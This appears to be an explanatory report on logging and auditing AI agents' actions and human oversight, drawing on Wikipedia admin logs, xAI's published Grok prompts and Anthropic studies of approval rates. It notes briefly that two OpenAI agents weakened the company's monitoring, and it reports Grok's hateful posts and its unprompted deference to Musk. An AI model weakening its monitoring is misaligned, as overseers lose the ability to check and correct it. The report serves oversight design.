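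A stronger check is to compare the log with records the operator doesn't control. If the payment company lists 980 refunds for March and the shop's log contains only 960, at least 20 are missing from the log. The shop should match individual refunds, not just totals, because 20 missing entries and 20 duplicates would cancel out. The comparison of X's transparency report with the EU database is similar, but X produced both of those records, while the payment company has its own reasons to count refunds correctly.

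Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that, even then, their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with an operator who controls every participant. An auditor also has to know which services to ask. If an agent uses stolen credentials on a website that the shop has never heard of, nobody will think to request that website's records.

The shop could also test its recorder by taking known actions and checking that the log lists them. If the recorder loses 1% of actions at random, 300 test actions have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, by the same formula as for random samples of entries. This test can catch faults such as the one that stopped MetaFilter's log from listing deleted posts, but not an employee who removes only embarrassing entries, because that person would leave the test entries in place.

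Certificate Transparency solves this better by making unlogged certificates useless. Similarly, a payment company could refuse any refund request an agent sends without a receipt from an outside log. The shop would then have to log every such request. This would cover payments and many other actions that are hard to undo, but not actions like reading a file, which involve no outside company that could refuse them.

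### How Wikipedia records its administrators

The log so far covers the agent's actions, but people's decisions also affect what an agent does. Suppose that on Monday 2 March, a developer at the shop removed item names from the order search to make it faster. The next day, the agent guessed and cancelled the glasses. The agent's log contains the search and the cancellation but not the developer's decision, so a reader would blame the agent for the whole mistake.

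Wikipedia records administrators' actions much as it records edits. When an administrator blocks an editor, deletes a page or restricts who can edit one, the software adds an entry to a public log with the administrator's name, the time and any reason given. Administrators can't quietly delete these entries, and hiding part of one creates another public entry, except in suppressions. People with direct access to the database could still alter the record, so it isn't tamper-evident in the technical sense.

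Administrators can lose their powers because of actions recorded in the log. In April 2007 an administrator called Robdurbar deleted Wikipedia's main page and blocked several other administrators. Those administrators could see from the log who was responsible, and the account lost its powers the same day. Less urgent cases go to an elected committee of editors that settles serious disputes and cites individual log entries in its decisions. Since 2024 editors of the English-language Wikipedia have also been able to petition for an administrator's recall. If 25 established editors sign within a month, the administrator must win a new vote to keep the role.

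Lemmy's *Moderation* explains that moderators and administrators form a ranked list, and those higher up can remove those below them. Members can read in the log what the person at the top has done, but they can't vote that person out.

Wikipedia's log is less useful for checking when administrators fail to act. If an administrator blocks one side of an argument and ignores the same behaviour on the other, the log contains only the block. Somebody has to search the edit histories to find the behaviour the administrator ignored.

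### Which acts of oversight belong in the log?

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They argue that every important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions.

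An action log that starts with the agent's first tool call can't meet this standard. The table lists what the log would also need to record about the people and programs in charge.

| Act of oversight | What the entry should contain | What it would show in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Giving or changing instructions | The full text, who changed it and who reviewed the change | Whether anyone had told the agent to prefer newer orders |
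| Granting or removing permissions | What the agent may do without asking, who allowed it and until when | Whether the agent could cancel orders by itself |
| Approving or refusing an action | The request as the overseer saw it, the answer, and whether a person or a program gave it | Whether a clerk saw the word "kettle" |
| Overriding the agent | What the agent was about to do, what happened instead and why | Whether staff had already corrected similar guesses |
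| Changing tools or monitoring | What changed, who changed it, and when any check was off | That item names disappeared on 2 March |

Programs carry out many of these acts, so each program's entries should include its version and the rule it applied. Staff who can edit the agent's instructions shouldn't be able to edit the record of those changes. The agent shouldn't be able to edit that record either, given that two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring.

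### What readers learned from Grok's instructions

The AI company xAI began publishing its chatbot Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) after an employee misused it. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that somebody, whom it didn't name, had changed the prompt early on 14 May without the required review.

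xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and it started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub stores the versions with Git, which links them by hash. If xAI rewrote the history, anyone with an earlier copy could therefore notice.

The published prompts soon let journalists report two changes to Grok's instructions without a leak from xAI. In early July, readers saw that xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the line the same day.

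But the public line may not have been the main cause. xAI later blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had brought back some old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. The code that inserted them wasn't among the published prompts, so readers couldn't tell exactly what Grok had been told, even though the published prompts were accurate.

That month, users also noticed that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes searched for posts by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. Simon Willison, who also investigated the email to Rob Pike, found no instruction to do this in Grok 4's system prompt, so the behavior seems to have come from the model itself. xAI then added an instruction to stop it and published the change.

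The shop could avoid part of this problem by logging a hash of everything the model received as instructions at the start of each run, including text inserted by other software. An investigator could then check whether the agent was using the instructions on file. This wouldn't explain habits that came from training, but it would rule out a secret instruction as their cause.

### What does a recorded approval prove?

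People who use agents a lot often stop approving actions one by one, so approvals may not be the best evidence of human oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

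Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Another possible explanation is that experienced users gave the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. A log that records only approvals would make these users look as if they had stopped supervising, so it should also include their interruptions, the agent's questions to them, and when they switched approvals off.

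Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but its later figures suggest that approving individual commands is a poor safeguard.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users were being careless, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more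 requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so a careful professional might have refused more than 13.6%. The study also supported a product decision Anthropic wanted to make. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still get past human reviewers.

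In the earlier calculation for an action that risked $5,000 of lasting harm, an approver who caught 60% of mistakes cut the expected cost by more than half. An approver who catches 13.6% cuts it only from $51.50 to about $46.50 per action.

People seem to pay more attention when there is more to decide. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so they evidently weren't clicking "approve" by reflex. But many of them may have just wanted a different approach, and people can miss errors in a plausible plan.

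In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many Claude Code users. A log that records an action as "approved" therefore has to include who or what approved it. If a user once ticked "don't ask again" and a program has since let similar commands through, putting the user's name next to each command would be misleading.

Reviewers of finished code may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews that 400 people wrote of changes proposed by coding agents in 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and detailed comments fell by 22%. This second comparison may exaggerate the shift if the busiest reviewers wrote more of the later reviews.

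Approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than well-founded trust does. But they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible.

The same study shows why a log needs more than the time of each approval. The median time between the agent's proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. The changes had probably just waited longer in a queue, but anyone who saw only these times might conclude that people were reviewing more carefully. The log should record when the overseer opened a request, what the screen showed and when they answered.

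Even that can't prove that the overseer was paying attention. The shop could test this by occasionally inserting a request that is clearly wrong, such as cancelling a set of glasses for a customer who asked about a kettle, and blocking the action even if it is approved. A clerk who catches 60% of mistakes has about a one in 10,000 chance of approving ten such requests in a row.
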